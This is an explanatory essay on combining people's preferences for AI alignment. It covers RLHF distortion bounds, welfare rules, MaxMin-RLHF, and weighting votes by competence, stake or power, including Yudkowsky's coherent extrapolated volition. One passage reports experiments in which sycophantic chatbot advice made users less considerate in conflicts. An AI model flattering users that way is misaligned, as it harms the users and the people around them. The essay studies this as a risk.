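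There is less evidence that personalisation narrows what people believe. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that models that both adapt to users and persuade them could create an echo chamber around each person. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes personalised models as more persuasive than generic ones, but leaves open how far current assistants already align with users' opinions. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study which found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive, and another which found that personalising political arguments had only a small effect compared with changing the model's size or training.

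Akbulut and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some had a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, some had one that knew their survey answers, and the rest had one with no personal information. Repeated use accounted for most of the change in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed, but personalisation did affect people's attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. Five days is probably too short for an echo chamber to form, so the modest effects are only partly reassuring.

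Relationship advice also affects partners, friends and relatives, who have no say in how the user sets up the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to be considerate in conflicts. Their own study measured effects on the chatbot's users, not on the people they discussed. Letting users choose a chatbot that always takes their side could therefore satisfy every user and still leave many people worse off.

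Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prefer a small number of modes to a separate model for each person, partly to avoid echo chambers. Outsiders could also examine five modes much more easily than a million personal models. But users could still choose the mode that agrees with them and never see the others, so each mode should probably include the strongest opposing arguments on contested questions.

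### Which decisions cannot be split?

Separate modes suit choices that are the user's own business, such as how blunt the chatbot is. They can't settle whether a chatbot should help someone build a weapon, because one permissive mode would endanger everyone. A kidney-allocation system also can't follow each patient's own view of who should come first. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to assume shared standards for safety, even though that assumption fails for many other questions.

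Personalisation still requires some collective decisions, such as which modes to offer and when possible harm to others overrides a user's choice. If a parent wants a tutor that teaches only one side of a moral dispute, the child's interests count too, and people will disagree about how much. Personalisation can reduce the number of questions that need a common answer, but developers still need an aggregation rule for the rest. If that rule is a bare majority vote, 51 people with a mild preference could impose a serious harm on the other 49.

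## Can strengths of preference be measured and added up?

To stop a majority with mild preferences from imposing a serious harm, a developer needs to know how strongly people feel. The comparisons that developers collect for RLHF contain only indirect evidence of this.

Suppose a developer asks many people to choose between two answers, *y* and *z*. People are somewhat inconsistent, so each has some probability of choosing *y*. For 80% of them that probability is 0.62, and for the other 20% it is 0.04. If each person answers once, *y* wins 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 50.4% of the comparisons.

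If the Bradley-Terry formula holds for each person separately, someone's probability of choosing *y* depends on how much more utility they get from *y* than from *z*. Choosing *y* over *z* gives each person in the majority a gain of log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 and each person in the minority a loss of log(0.96/0.04) = 3.18. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 3.18, or about −0.24, so *y* wins the vote but gives people less utility on average than *z*.

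The developer couldn't tell this from the data. If everyone were nearly indifferent and chose *y* with probability 0.504, *y* would also win 50.4% of the comparisons, but the average gain would be slightly positive. If each person answers only once, these two populations look identical however many people respond.

Halpern and colleagues explain that average utility cannot be identified in this way unless the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. Increasing the difference from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, but going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%. Vote totals therefore understate strong preferences relative to mild ones.

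### How much average utility can a method lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far this can reduce average utility. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

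They put every utility on a scale from 0 to 1, multiply the difference in utility between two answers by a number *s*, and apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each person. The larger *s* is, the more consistently people choose what they prefer. Someone who gets utility 1 from one answer and 0 from another chooses the first 73% of the time if *s* = 1, and 99.3% if *s* = 5.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

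(*s*/2) · (1 + e^−*s*) / (1 − e^−*s*).

This is about 1.08 for *s* = 1, 2.53 for *s* = 5 and 5.00 for *s* = 10. Consistent people make the problem worse because they nearly always choose the answer they prefer, whether they prefer it slightly or greatly. Their choices therefore reveal little about how strong their preferences are.

The proof uses a population much like the one above. Let *s* = 5, and suppose a fifth of people get utility 1 from answer *a* and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets nothing from *a* and 0.1 from each of the others. Then *a* wins about 50.1% of its comparisons with each rival, and the rivals tie with one another. A tiny change in the size of the groups would make every pair an exact tie, and a method could then pick *a* only by luck. But *a* has an average utility of 0.2 and each rival has 0.08, so picking a rival reduces average utility by a factor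 of 2.5.

The table compares common methods with this limit when *s* is large. It includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. The penalty is the usual one for drifting from the starting model.

| Method | Distortion without the penalty | Distortion with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about *s* | Can grow exponentially with *s* |
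| Nash learning | About *s*/2 | About *s*/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About *s*/2 | About *s*/2 |

Nash learning, which trains a model to win comparisons against any rival policy, is therefore as good as any method can be by this measure. Without the penalty, RLHF chooses the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion grows no faster than *s*². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered this upper bound to twice the theoretical minimum when people rank all the options according to the Luce model. Copeland's rule has the same upper bound.

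They also found that rules based only on first choices do much worse. Plurality's distortion can grow exponentially with *s* if there are enough options. Picking a random person's favourite, the ideal behind Kim and colleagues' proportional method, has a distortion that grows in proportion to the number of options. Everyone may have a different favourite that nobody else likes, even when there is a compromise they would all like nearly as much.

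The exponential result for RLHF requires particular unfavourable conditions. As a numerical example of Gölz and colleagues' construction, let *s* = 10 and suppose that 2 people in every 10,000 get utility 1 from answer *b* and nothing from *a* or *c*. The other 9,998 get 1 from *c*, 0.1 from *a* and nothing from *b*. In the data, *a* and *b* are almost never compared with each other, and both nearly always lose to *c*. But *b* loses slightly less often because its two supporters reliably choose it, so RLHF scores *b* above *a*.

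This would be harmless if the model could switch to *c*. But if the starting model almost never produces *c*, the penalty keeps it rare, and training moves the model towards *b* instead of *a*. Average utility is then about 0.0002 when it could have been 0.1. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the loss can have no upper limit, even for a fixed *s*, if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently.

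*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author with the original paper, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. For a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to *s* × *B*, where *B* is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting model's output. A hundredfold mismatch gives a *B* of about 4.6. With no mismatch, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible distortion, so the exponential loss is mainly a risk for developers who reuse comparisons collected for another model.

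A method can do well on average and still do badly for one group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, achieve the optimal bound for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. Their method keeps a lottery over answers for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the lotteries of all the groups that user belongs to, then updates them from the user's single comparison. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about ten times as many people when the smallest group is 1% of the population as when it is 10%.

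They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. These modest figures suggest that ordinary disagreements may cause much less distortion than the worst cases in the theorems. But some harms a chatbot could cause are much worse than a bad coffee.

### What can richer questions recover?

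Asking each person for a second comparison can reveal strong support that a single comparison misses. In the example where every pair is nearly tied, suppose each person compares one answer with two different rivals. About 31% of people would choose *a* both times, because its supporters choose it almost every time. For each of the other answers, the figure would be about 25%, so the developer could identify *a* as the answer with strong support.

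Halpern and colleagues report a more general result for models in which utility depends on an answer's features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person reveal the full distribution of voter types in the population. The developer can then optimise average utility or any other measure of welfare. Another result is that, under suitable conditions, asking people to pick the best of three answers identifies their utilities almost completely.

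Extra comparisons help only if the training method keeps track of who made them. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each person makes several comparisons. Both methods pool the comparisons and avoid options that lose every head-to-head vote, even though such an option can have the highest average utility.

Developers could also ask people the same question repeatedly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many repeats it takes to rank AI models by average utility. The obvious method is to estimate each person's difference in utility between two models and average the estimates. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the developer would naturally cap each estimate at 1. But when someone's true difference is 1, errors can only lower the capped estimate, and averaging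 over more people doesn't remove this bias. To distinguish models whose average utilities are half as far apart, this method needs about four times as many repeats per person.

A better method gives someone who chooses *y* in *W* out of *d* comparisons a score of *H*(*W*) − *H*(*d* − *W*), where *H*(*k*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* and *H*(0) = 0. Halving the gap between models then requires only a fixed number of extra comparisons per person, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better. In the example where *y* won 50.4% of comparisons, the expected average score is 0.008 with one comparison per person and 0.002 with three. With four it is −0.015, which correctly shows that *y* is worse, and with more comparisons it approaches −0.24. Another of their methods randomly varies how many comparisons it uses from each person and needs only a constant number on average.

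Current data falls short of this. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare answers from different chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes each, and these weren't repeats of the same comparison. Aiyer and Shao also assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, but someone who sees the same two answers four times will probably remember their earlier choice and repeat it, which would make a mild preference look as strong as an intense one. Comparisons of different answers on the same theme might avoid this, though they would measure something slightly different.

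Strength of preference can also be estimated without relying on inconsistency. Halpern and colleagues note that the time people take to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) instead uses how much people would pay for the better answer, partly because raters are often unsure how to put a number on an answer's quality. But willingness to pay also depends on how much money a person has.

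### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

Even with perfect measurements, a developer would still have to combine them. The best-known argument for adding them up is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns preferences over lotteries, such as a 50% chance of one outcome and a 50% chance of another, and has three premises:

- *Individual rationality*: each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. They are complete and transitive. Replacing one possible outcome of a lottery with a better one always improves the lottery. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.
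- *Collective rationality*: the group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If at least one person prefers a lottery and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too.

Harsanyi proved that the group must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *wₙuₙ*, with every weight above zero.

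Unanimity implies that the group's utility depends only on the individuals' utilities, because the group must be indifferent whenever everyone is. In a coin toss between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two outcomes, and collective rationality requires the same of the group's expected utility. A function that preserves averages in this way has to be a weighted sum.

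The theorem doesn't fix the weights. A group that gave one person a weight of 1,000 and everyone else a weight of 1 would satisfy every premise. The weights have no meaning until someone chooses a scale for each person's utility, since multiplying a person's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. Justifying equal weights requires a common scale for everyone's utility and a separate ethical argument that people should count equally.

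Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being. They describe how people choose between lotteries, so they depend on attitudes to risk. Someone might turn down a gamble because each extra gain would improve their life less than the one before, or because they dislike gambling. Either reason can lead to the same utilities, so adding them up does not necessarily give total well-being.

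Sen also objected to ignoring how utility is distributed. In one of his examples, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any income as someone else. Maximising the sum of utilities would give the disabled person less income, although they are already worse off. Similarly, a developer that maximised total benefit might neglect users whose language its chatbot handles badly, because improvements for them would cost more.

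Comparing utilities between people is also a problem. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. The Bradley-Terry formula treats consistency as strength of feeling, so that a difference of 1 in utility means a person chooses the better answer 73% of the time. This unit may not be comparable between people. Suppose two raters care equally about an answer, but one is distracted and chooses it 73% of the time, while the other is careful and chooses it 95% of the time. The formula assigns the careful rater a preference about three times as strong. Gölz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that *s* is the same for everyone and that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. These assumptions are convenient for proving theorems but hard to check.

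Some people also refuse to trade certain values for any benefit. Someone might believe that a chatbot should never help a person end their life, whatever the benefits. If they would also reject even a tiny chance of this happening, they violate the premise that a small enough chance of any outcome can be outweighed, and no finite utility represents their view. The developer could assign them a huge number, but then a few such people can outvote everyone else. If the developer instead caps every utility at 1, their conviction counts no more than someone else's strong dislike of emojis. Many people who say "never" probably do accept small risks, so a cap seems less bad, but it overrides the view of anyone who means "never" literally.

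### Sum, product or worst-off?

A *social welfare function* combines individual utilities into one number. The utilitarian version adds them up. The *Nash* version, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies them. The *maximin* version, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the lowest.

Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both answers have the same total utility, so adding utilities ranks them equally. Multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the equal answer and 3 for the unequal one, so the Nash rule chooses the equal answer. Maximin also chooses it, because the worst-off people get 2 rather than 1. If the better-off half got slightly more than 3, adding utilities would favour the unequal answer, while the other two rules would still choose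 the equal one.

| Alternative to 2 for everyone | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 for half, 1 for half | Tie | Equal answer | Equal answer |
| 3.5 for half, 1 for half | Unequal answer | Equal answer | Equal answer |
| 5 for half, 1 for half | Unequal answer | Unequal answer | Equal answer |

The rules also require different measurements. The sum requires gains and losses to be comparable between people, while maximin requires their levels of utility to be comparable. The product doesn't require comparable units, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten never changes the order, but it does require a meaningful zero. If we add 10 to every utility in the middle row, the unequal answer has the higher product, 148.5 to 144.

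In bargaining theory, the zero point on each person's utility scale is the outcome they get if the parties fail to agree. A developer who used the Nash rule to decide how a chatbot handles assisted dying would have to choose that outcome. If the chatbot refuses by default, people who want it to refuse have little to lose from failing to agree, which gives them a strong bargaining position.

Harsanyi's theorem also shows a drawback of maximizing the product of utilities. Suppose a developer can give everyone a utility of 2, or toss a fair coin to decide which half of the users gets 3.1 and which half gets 1.1. Everyone prefers the coin toss because its expected utility is 2.1. But if the developer applies the rule to final outcomes, the equal answer has a product of 4 and either result of the toss has a product of 3.41, so the developer keeps the equal answer against everyone's wishes. Applying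 the rule to expected utilities gives the coin toss a product of 4.41 and selects it. The group then prefers the toss to either of its possible results, which violates collective rationality. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that this preference is reasonable because a fair coin gives both sides a chance. His defence is plausible when people can see that the process was fair, but few chatbot users would be able to see this.

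### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the maximin rule to groups of raters. They start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They then refit each reward model to its raters, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. During the final stage of training, they repeatedly find the group that the language model serves worst and train the model towards that group's preferences.

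In a small test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded reviews, while the maximin method produced short, positive ones. Compromise was easy in this case because the two preferences are compatible.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 to simulate the raters. When two groups with different tastes were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority but only 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

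Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained models' answers to the original model's. On one pair of groups, the maximin model won 57.5% and 60% of the time, while ordinary RLHF won 55% and 45% when one group had ten times as many raters as the other. But the maximin method had learned its reward models from equal groups, so a fairer comparison is with ordinary RLHF trained on equal groups, which won 56% and 52%. On the other two pairs, the maximin model beat that baseline by about one to three percentage points, a difference of one or two answers on the 50 test prompts.

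Deciding which group is worst off is also difficult. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model makes that group look better off without changing the model's predictions. The developer has to choose a zero point for each group, for example by measuring the group's gain over the starting model. A group that the starting model served badly might then look no worse off than the others.

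### Which rule do people favour?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) showed American adults three health policies at a time, each affecting three equally large groups, and asked them to pick the best compromise. The policies reduced waiting times, travel times or costs, or lengthened people's lives. In one scenario, one policy would save two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The unequal policy has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

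In the main experiment, each condition had 102 participants, who gave 216 responses to scenarios where the sum and the product favoured different policies. Some participants saw charts as well as numbers. One chart showed the sum as an area, and another showed the product as a volume.

| Display | Chose the product's policy | Chose the sum's policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |
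| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |

People favoured the product rule most when their chart illustrated the sum, so the charts probably didn't create the preference. The result for people shown only numbers is weaker, partly because they found the task hard. When both rules favoured the same policy, they chose it only 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

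Participants also preferred the product's policies to those of the worst-off rule. This fits earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues cite, in which people preferred maximising the total to helping only the worst-off group. The product also did better than a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, at every size of penalty for which the two rules disagreed. Most people seem willing to give up some total benefit for equality, but not an unlimited amount.

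Moore and colleagues interpret their results as support for *contractualism*, the view that a fair decision is one that everyone involved could agree to, but a utilitarian could explain them too. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so someone who thinks that each extra dollar matters less than the last could add up well-being and still choose the policy with the highest product. The same may be true of minutes saved or even years of life. Developers can therefore learn more from the experiments about which compromises people find acceptable than about the principle behind them.

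The choice between sum and product may also matter only occasionally. The two rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases (0.7%) based on Moral Machine, a large survey about whom self-driving cars should spare. They disagreed in 17% of randomly generated policy scenarios, so the rate depends heavily on the numbers used. All the groups in the policy scenarios were the same size, so participants never had to weigh a small gain for 80% of people against a serious loss for the other 20%.

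## Should some people's votes count for more?

Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how much each person's utility should count. A *voting weight* is the number that multiplies a person's vote or utility before an aggregation rule combines it with everyone else's. Unequal weights violate anonymity, but people have argued for them on grounds of competence, stakes, contribution and status. Some of these arguments are much better than others.

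### Should better judges get more votes?

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), argued that everyone should have a voice but not an equal one. When two people disagree about a matter that concerns them both, one has to give way, and Mill thought it worse if the person with better judgement did. In private matters, he thought people may follow their own opinion, however much wiser someone else is.

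Mill's argument also needs a way to tell who judges better, which he thought impossible for individuals but roughly achievable for large groups. He suggested giving extra votes to university graduates, members of the professions, and people who had worked successfully for perhaps three years in a job that demanded more thought. In an earlier scheme, which Econlib quotes, an unskilled labourer had one vote and a skilled worker had more. Anyone, however poor, could earn extra votes by passing an examination. He rejected wealth as a qualification because getting rich depends too much on luck. He also insisted that the people with extra votes must never outweigh everyone else, or they could pass laws for their own benefit.

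The tests for deciding who gets extra votes are the weak point of Mill's proposal. He assumed that employers are on average more intelligent than labourers, but occupation also depends on class and schooling. Labourers would lose influence over decisions about wages and working conditions because of their jobs, and an examination would help only people with time to study.

The contemporary philosopher Jason Brennan bases his argument instead on the rights of the people who have to live with a decision. He argues that anyone who forces a high-stakes decision on others should be competent and decide competently. In his view, many voters are uninformed or irrational, so letting them all vote wrongs everyone else. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan first argued that such voters should choose to abstain, and later that the state should deny them the vote. He considers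 *epistocracy*, or rule by the informed, at least less unjust than universal suffrage. The argument applies better to an AI system that governments use to make binding decisions than to a chatbot, since dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot.

### The best weights when there is a right answer

In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out how much weight competence should get in an ideal case. A group shares a goal and must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Beforehand, either option is equally likely to be correct. Each voter is right with a known probability *p*, independently of the others. The group is most likely to choose correctly if each voter's weight is

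log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A voter supports an option with probability *p* if it is correct and 1 − *p* if it is wrong. Each vote for the option therefore multiplies the odds that it is correct by *p*/(1 − *p*), and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9 and gets a weight of 2.20, the natural log of 9. A vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5 and gets a weight of 0.41. Five such people have a combined weight of 2.03, so the expert narrowly outweighs them. If all five disagree with the expert, the expert has a 54% chance of being right. If a sixth joined them, the group would outweigh the expert.

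With these weights, the group of six always follows the expert and is right 90% of the time. With equal votes and a coin toss to break ties, it would be right only 77% of the time. But if the competence test was wrong and the supposed expert is also right only 60% of the time, the group would be right 68% of the time with equal votes and 60% with the unequal weights.

Experts also matter less in large groups. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a simple majority of them is right about 98% of the time. If they all got their opinion from the same article, they would be closer to one independent voter than to 101. The same is true of experts who trained together.

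These weights could help a developer combine judgements about whether two medicines are safe to take together. But moral questions lack an independent standard, which is also a problem for the wisdom of crowds, so examiners would have to use their own moral views to mark people's answers about assisted dying. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), accept that informed people might deserve more power when everyone has the same interests. When interests conflict, they think experts should gain influence only by persuading others, because technical knowledge doesn't make anyone understand other people's interests or want to advance them.

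### Does knowing better give someone a right to rule?

*Estlund on Epistocracy* presents the case for rule by the knowledgeable as the argument that political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. One reply is that nobody knows more about politics than anyone else, but *Authority and Expertise* points out that this would make it hard to explain how people criticise politicians or choose between candidates.

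The philosopher David Estlund argues instead that even if a few citizens knew better than everyone else what the state should do, it wouldn't follow that the others had a duty to obey them. In his view, a justification for political power must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

Brennan replies that an epistocrat doesn't have to claim that experts have a right to rule, only that incompetent people have no right to rule others. This avoids Estlund's objection to the step from knowledge to authority, but someone still has to decide who is incompetent, and reasonable people will disagree about that too. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's reply doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy. Its more modest objection is that the available options may depend on who decides. For example, people might cooperate with a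 policy they helped to choose but resist a slightly better one that experts imposed.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would use competence only as a threshold, ignoring differences above it, and only where a publicly defensible test exists. Age works fairly well as a test for children, because most mature at similar ages and waiting carries no stigma. Children still have interests, so trustees should represent them, though the trustees need not be their parents. For the main political issues, Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest leaving this role to the whole electorate.

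### Should votes depend on what people have at stake?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. They start from equal respect, which is usually used to argue for equal votes. But equal votes don't show equal respect when they let people whom a decision barely affects override people whose lives it could ruin.

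They also prove a theorem about votes between two options, *y* and *z*. In its simplest form, each person's voting weight is the difference between their utilities for the two options, ignoring the sign, and everyone votes for the option that is better for them. Option *y* then wins exactly when its supporters would gain more in total than its opponents would lose, which is the same as

*u*₁(*y*) + … + *uₙ*(*y*) > *u*₁(*z*) + … + *uₙ*(*z*).

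The option with the higher total utility therefore always wins. If 51 people would each gain 1 from a policy and the other 49 would each lose 5, the policy loses by 245 to 51. Majorities also can't form a cycle, because the winner of each vote has the higher total. A group that wants to give priority to the worst-off can count gains to well-off people for less before it calculates the weights.

The weights have to change with each pair of options. If someone dreads a chatbot that refuses to discuss assisted dying, but hardly cares whether it summarises or recommends, their vote should count heavily when refusal is one of the two options and lightly when the choice is between the other two policies. People still have to vote, because a developer may know that terminally ill people have a lot at stake without knowing which policy they want.

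Stake weights give a person's vote more weight when a choice affects them more, but they still count everyone's utility equally. If a choice affects only one person, that person decides alone, as in the private sphere that Sen's minimal liberalism protects.

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) gives an example with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who supports it, and very slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes count equally, but pass if votes are weighted by stake. If each person gains 10 from their own proposal and loses 1 from each of the others, passing all three leaves everyone 8 better off.

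One worry is that rich people would get more votes because their property and investments give them a stake in more decisions. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power, to divide among the decisions that affect them. But a disabled person who relies on AI systems for work, health care and transport would have to divide their votes among many decisions, leaving fewer for each. Angell and Huseby respond to the worry about wealth by arguing that having a lot of money at stake doesn't necessarily give someone a strong interest. A billionaire may have a weaker interest in an investment than a poor community has in a site that is central to its way of life. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor ones.

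A harder question is who decides how much each person has at stake. People who report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't think strong feelings are enough and would measure interests using a theory of social justice, but people disagree about justice too. On assisted dying, terminally ill patients clearly have a stake, and so do disabled people who fear pressure to end their lives. A religious believer who considers the practice murder has almost no stake if only effects on one's own life count, but a large one if moral convictions count. Whoever decides what counts as a stake could therefore determine the result before anyone votes.

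Tanasoca, in *Proportionality in its place*, discusses having voters consider other people's stakes when they deliberate. This doesn't require an official to certify anyone's stakes, but it relies on voters' goodwill. Low turnout can have a similar effect by accident. If 60% of people mildly favour a policy and 40% strongly oppose it, the opponents win if they all vote and fewer than two thirds of the supporters do.

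Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer proportionality as a guideline rather than an exact formula, and this seems the most workable way to use it. A developer could leave private choices to users and consult heavily affected groups separately, without assigning a number to each person's stake.

### Do wealth and power earn a larger share?

Governments, investors and AI companies could refuse to join a scheme that gives each of their members one vote like everyone else. An agreement about AI achieves little if they ignore it, and they will respect it only if they do at least as well as they would without it, so a stable agreement may have to favour them. A reader makes this point in a comment on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page about Yudkowsky's proposal. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which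 the reader considers an odd way to avoid conflict.

Bargaining theory expresses this idea with a weighted version of the Nash rule. The parties choose the agreement that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*w*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (*uₙ* − *dₙ*)^*wₙ*,

where *uᵢ* is party *i*'s utility from the agreement, *dᵢ* is what it would get without one, and *wᵢ* is its bargaining weight.

Suppose a company and the public must divide 100 units of computing power, and each values every unit equally. Without an agreement, the company would get 40 units, the public would get 10, and conflict would waste the other 50. If they reach an agreement with equal weights, they split those 50 evenly, so the company gets 65 and the public gets 35. If the company has twice the public's weight, it gets about 73 and the public gets about 27.

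Power enters this formula in two places. The company's 40 units reflect its ability to walk away, and any offer above 40 is better for it than no deal. Its extra weight reflects how hard it can bargain, perhaps because it can wait. The need to keep the company in the agreement justifies giving it more than 40 units, but doesn't by itself justify the extra weight.

The main objection is that the formula turns existing power into a moral claim. A gun gives a robber a strong bargaining position and may make it wise to hand over your wallet, but it doesn't make the robber's preferences matter more. Rewarding power also encourages people to weaken each other before they negotiate. Without an agreement, the public would get 10 units. If the company could reduce that to zero, its own share under equal weights would rise from 65 to 70.

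Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with a more extreme example. Suppose that without an agreement, one randomly chosen person would become dictator. Most people would create a world worth 1 to everyone else, but 1% would create one worth −100. For everyone else, the expected value of refusing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would be better off getting nothing, which is worth 0, so the 1% could demand almost all the resources in return for doing no harm. Some concessions to powerful parties may be necessary to keep the peace, but developers should describe them as concessions rather than the group's values.

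A claim based on contribution is more sympathetic, because the people who build a system have done something useful. Yudkowsky's proposal on Arbital gives everyone alive equal weight in working out what humanity would want if better informed. The contributors then get a single yes-or-no vote on the result, weighted by how much they contributed and also based on their better-informed wishes. This protects against most people choosing something terrible, such as enslaving artificial minds. If the contributors reject the result, the system tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given power. If they reject the second result, the system shuts down. A veto gives contributors less control than extra votes on every detail would, but it helps only if they are less selfish than everyone else.

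### Is status a sign of good judgement?

Someone might give extra votes to judges, religious leaders, senior officials or famous scientists, on the grounds that institutions promote people with good judgement, so rank, office and reputation are evidence of it. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an online essay, proposes applying Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to a smaller group, such as Nobel Prize winners, instead of all humanity.

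Status is a poor substitute for a direct test of competence, though such a test is hard to design for moral questions. A Nobel Prize in physics shows that someone did important physics, but it is weak evidence that they understand what a dying patient needs. Promotion can also reward family connections, loyalty to superiors or a talent for self-promotion.

Even if status were some evidence of good judgement, it wouldn't justify a large advantage. Suppose high-status people were right 65% of the time on factual questions and everyone else 60% of the time. Nitzan and Paroush's formula would give each high-status person about one and a half times the weight of an ordinary voter.

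Famous people already have an audience before anyone votes, so giving them extra votes would count their reputation twice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider reputation and charisma illegitimate sources of unequal influence, but they do not object when a well-known person gives reasons that voters consider and accept.

### The case for equal votes

If none of these grounds supports a weight that people can agree on, equal votes are a natural default. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2018) connects "one person, one vote" with anonymity, which some theorists consider the minimum requirement for a democratic procedure.

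Another argument appeals to equal respect. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* argues that fairness requires an equal distribution of political power. In a passage quoted by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher Thomas Christiano compares disobeying a democratic law to treating oneself "like a god or the others like children". Demanding extra votes seems open to a similar charge. A public ruling that someone's judgement is inferior can damage their standing in other parts of life, so Mill was probably too optimistic in thinking that only a fool would take offence at wiser people having more votes. But when stakes are very unequal, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's objection still applies, and equal respect may require unequal votes.

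Equal votes also protect against abuse. Whoever sets the weights can favour their own side and claim that the weights reflect competence or stake. Anyone can check that each person has one vote, but few people could check a formula that combines exam results with estimates of people's interests. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that this protection is incomplete, because members of persistent minorities still have less power under majority rule. If the same 60% of people vote together on every issue, the other 40% never win, even though their votes count equally.

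The last argument for an equal split is that people who disagree about everything else could still agree on it. Yudkowsky (2004) argues in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagines asking people with opposed values, including terrorists, what advice they would give each other about programming a superintelligence. They may not recommend themselves by name, and the other side must be able to accept the advice. Yudkowsky expects them to recommend including the whole world. He also wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who programs the system.

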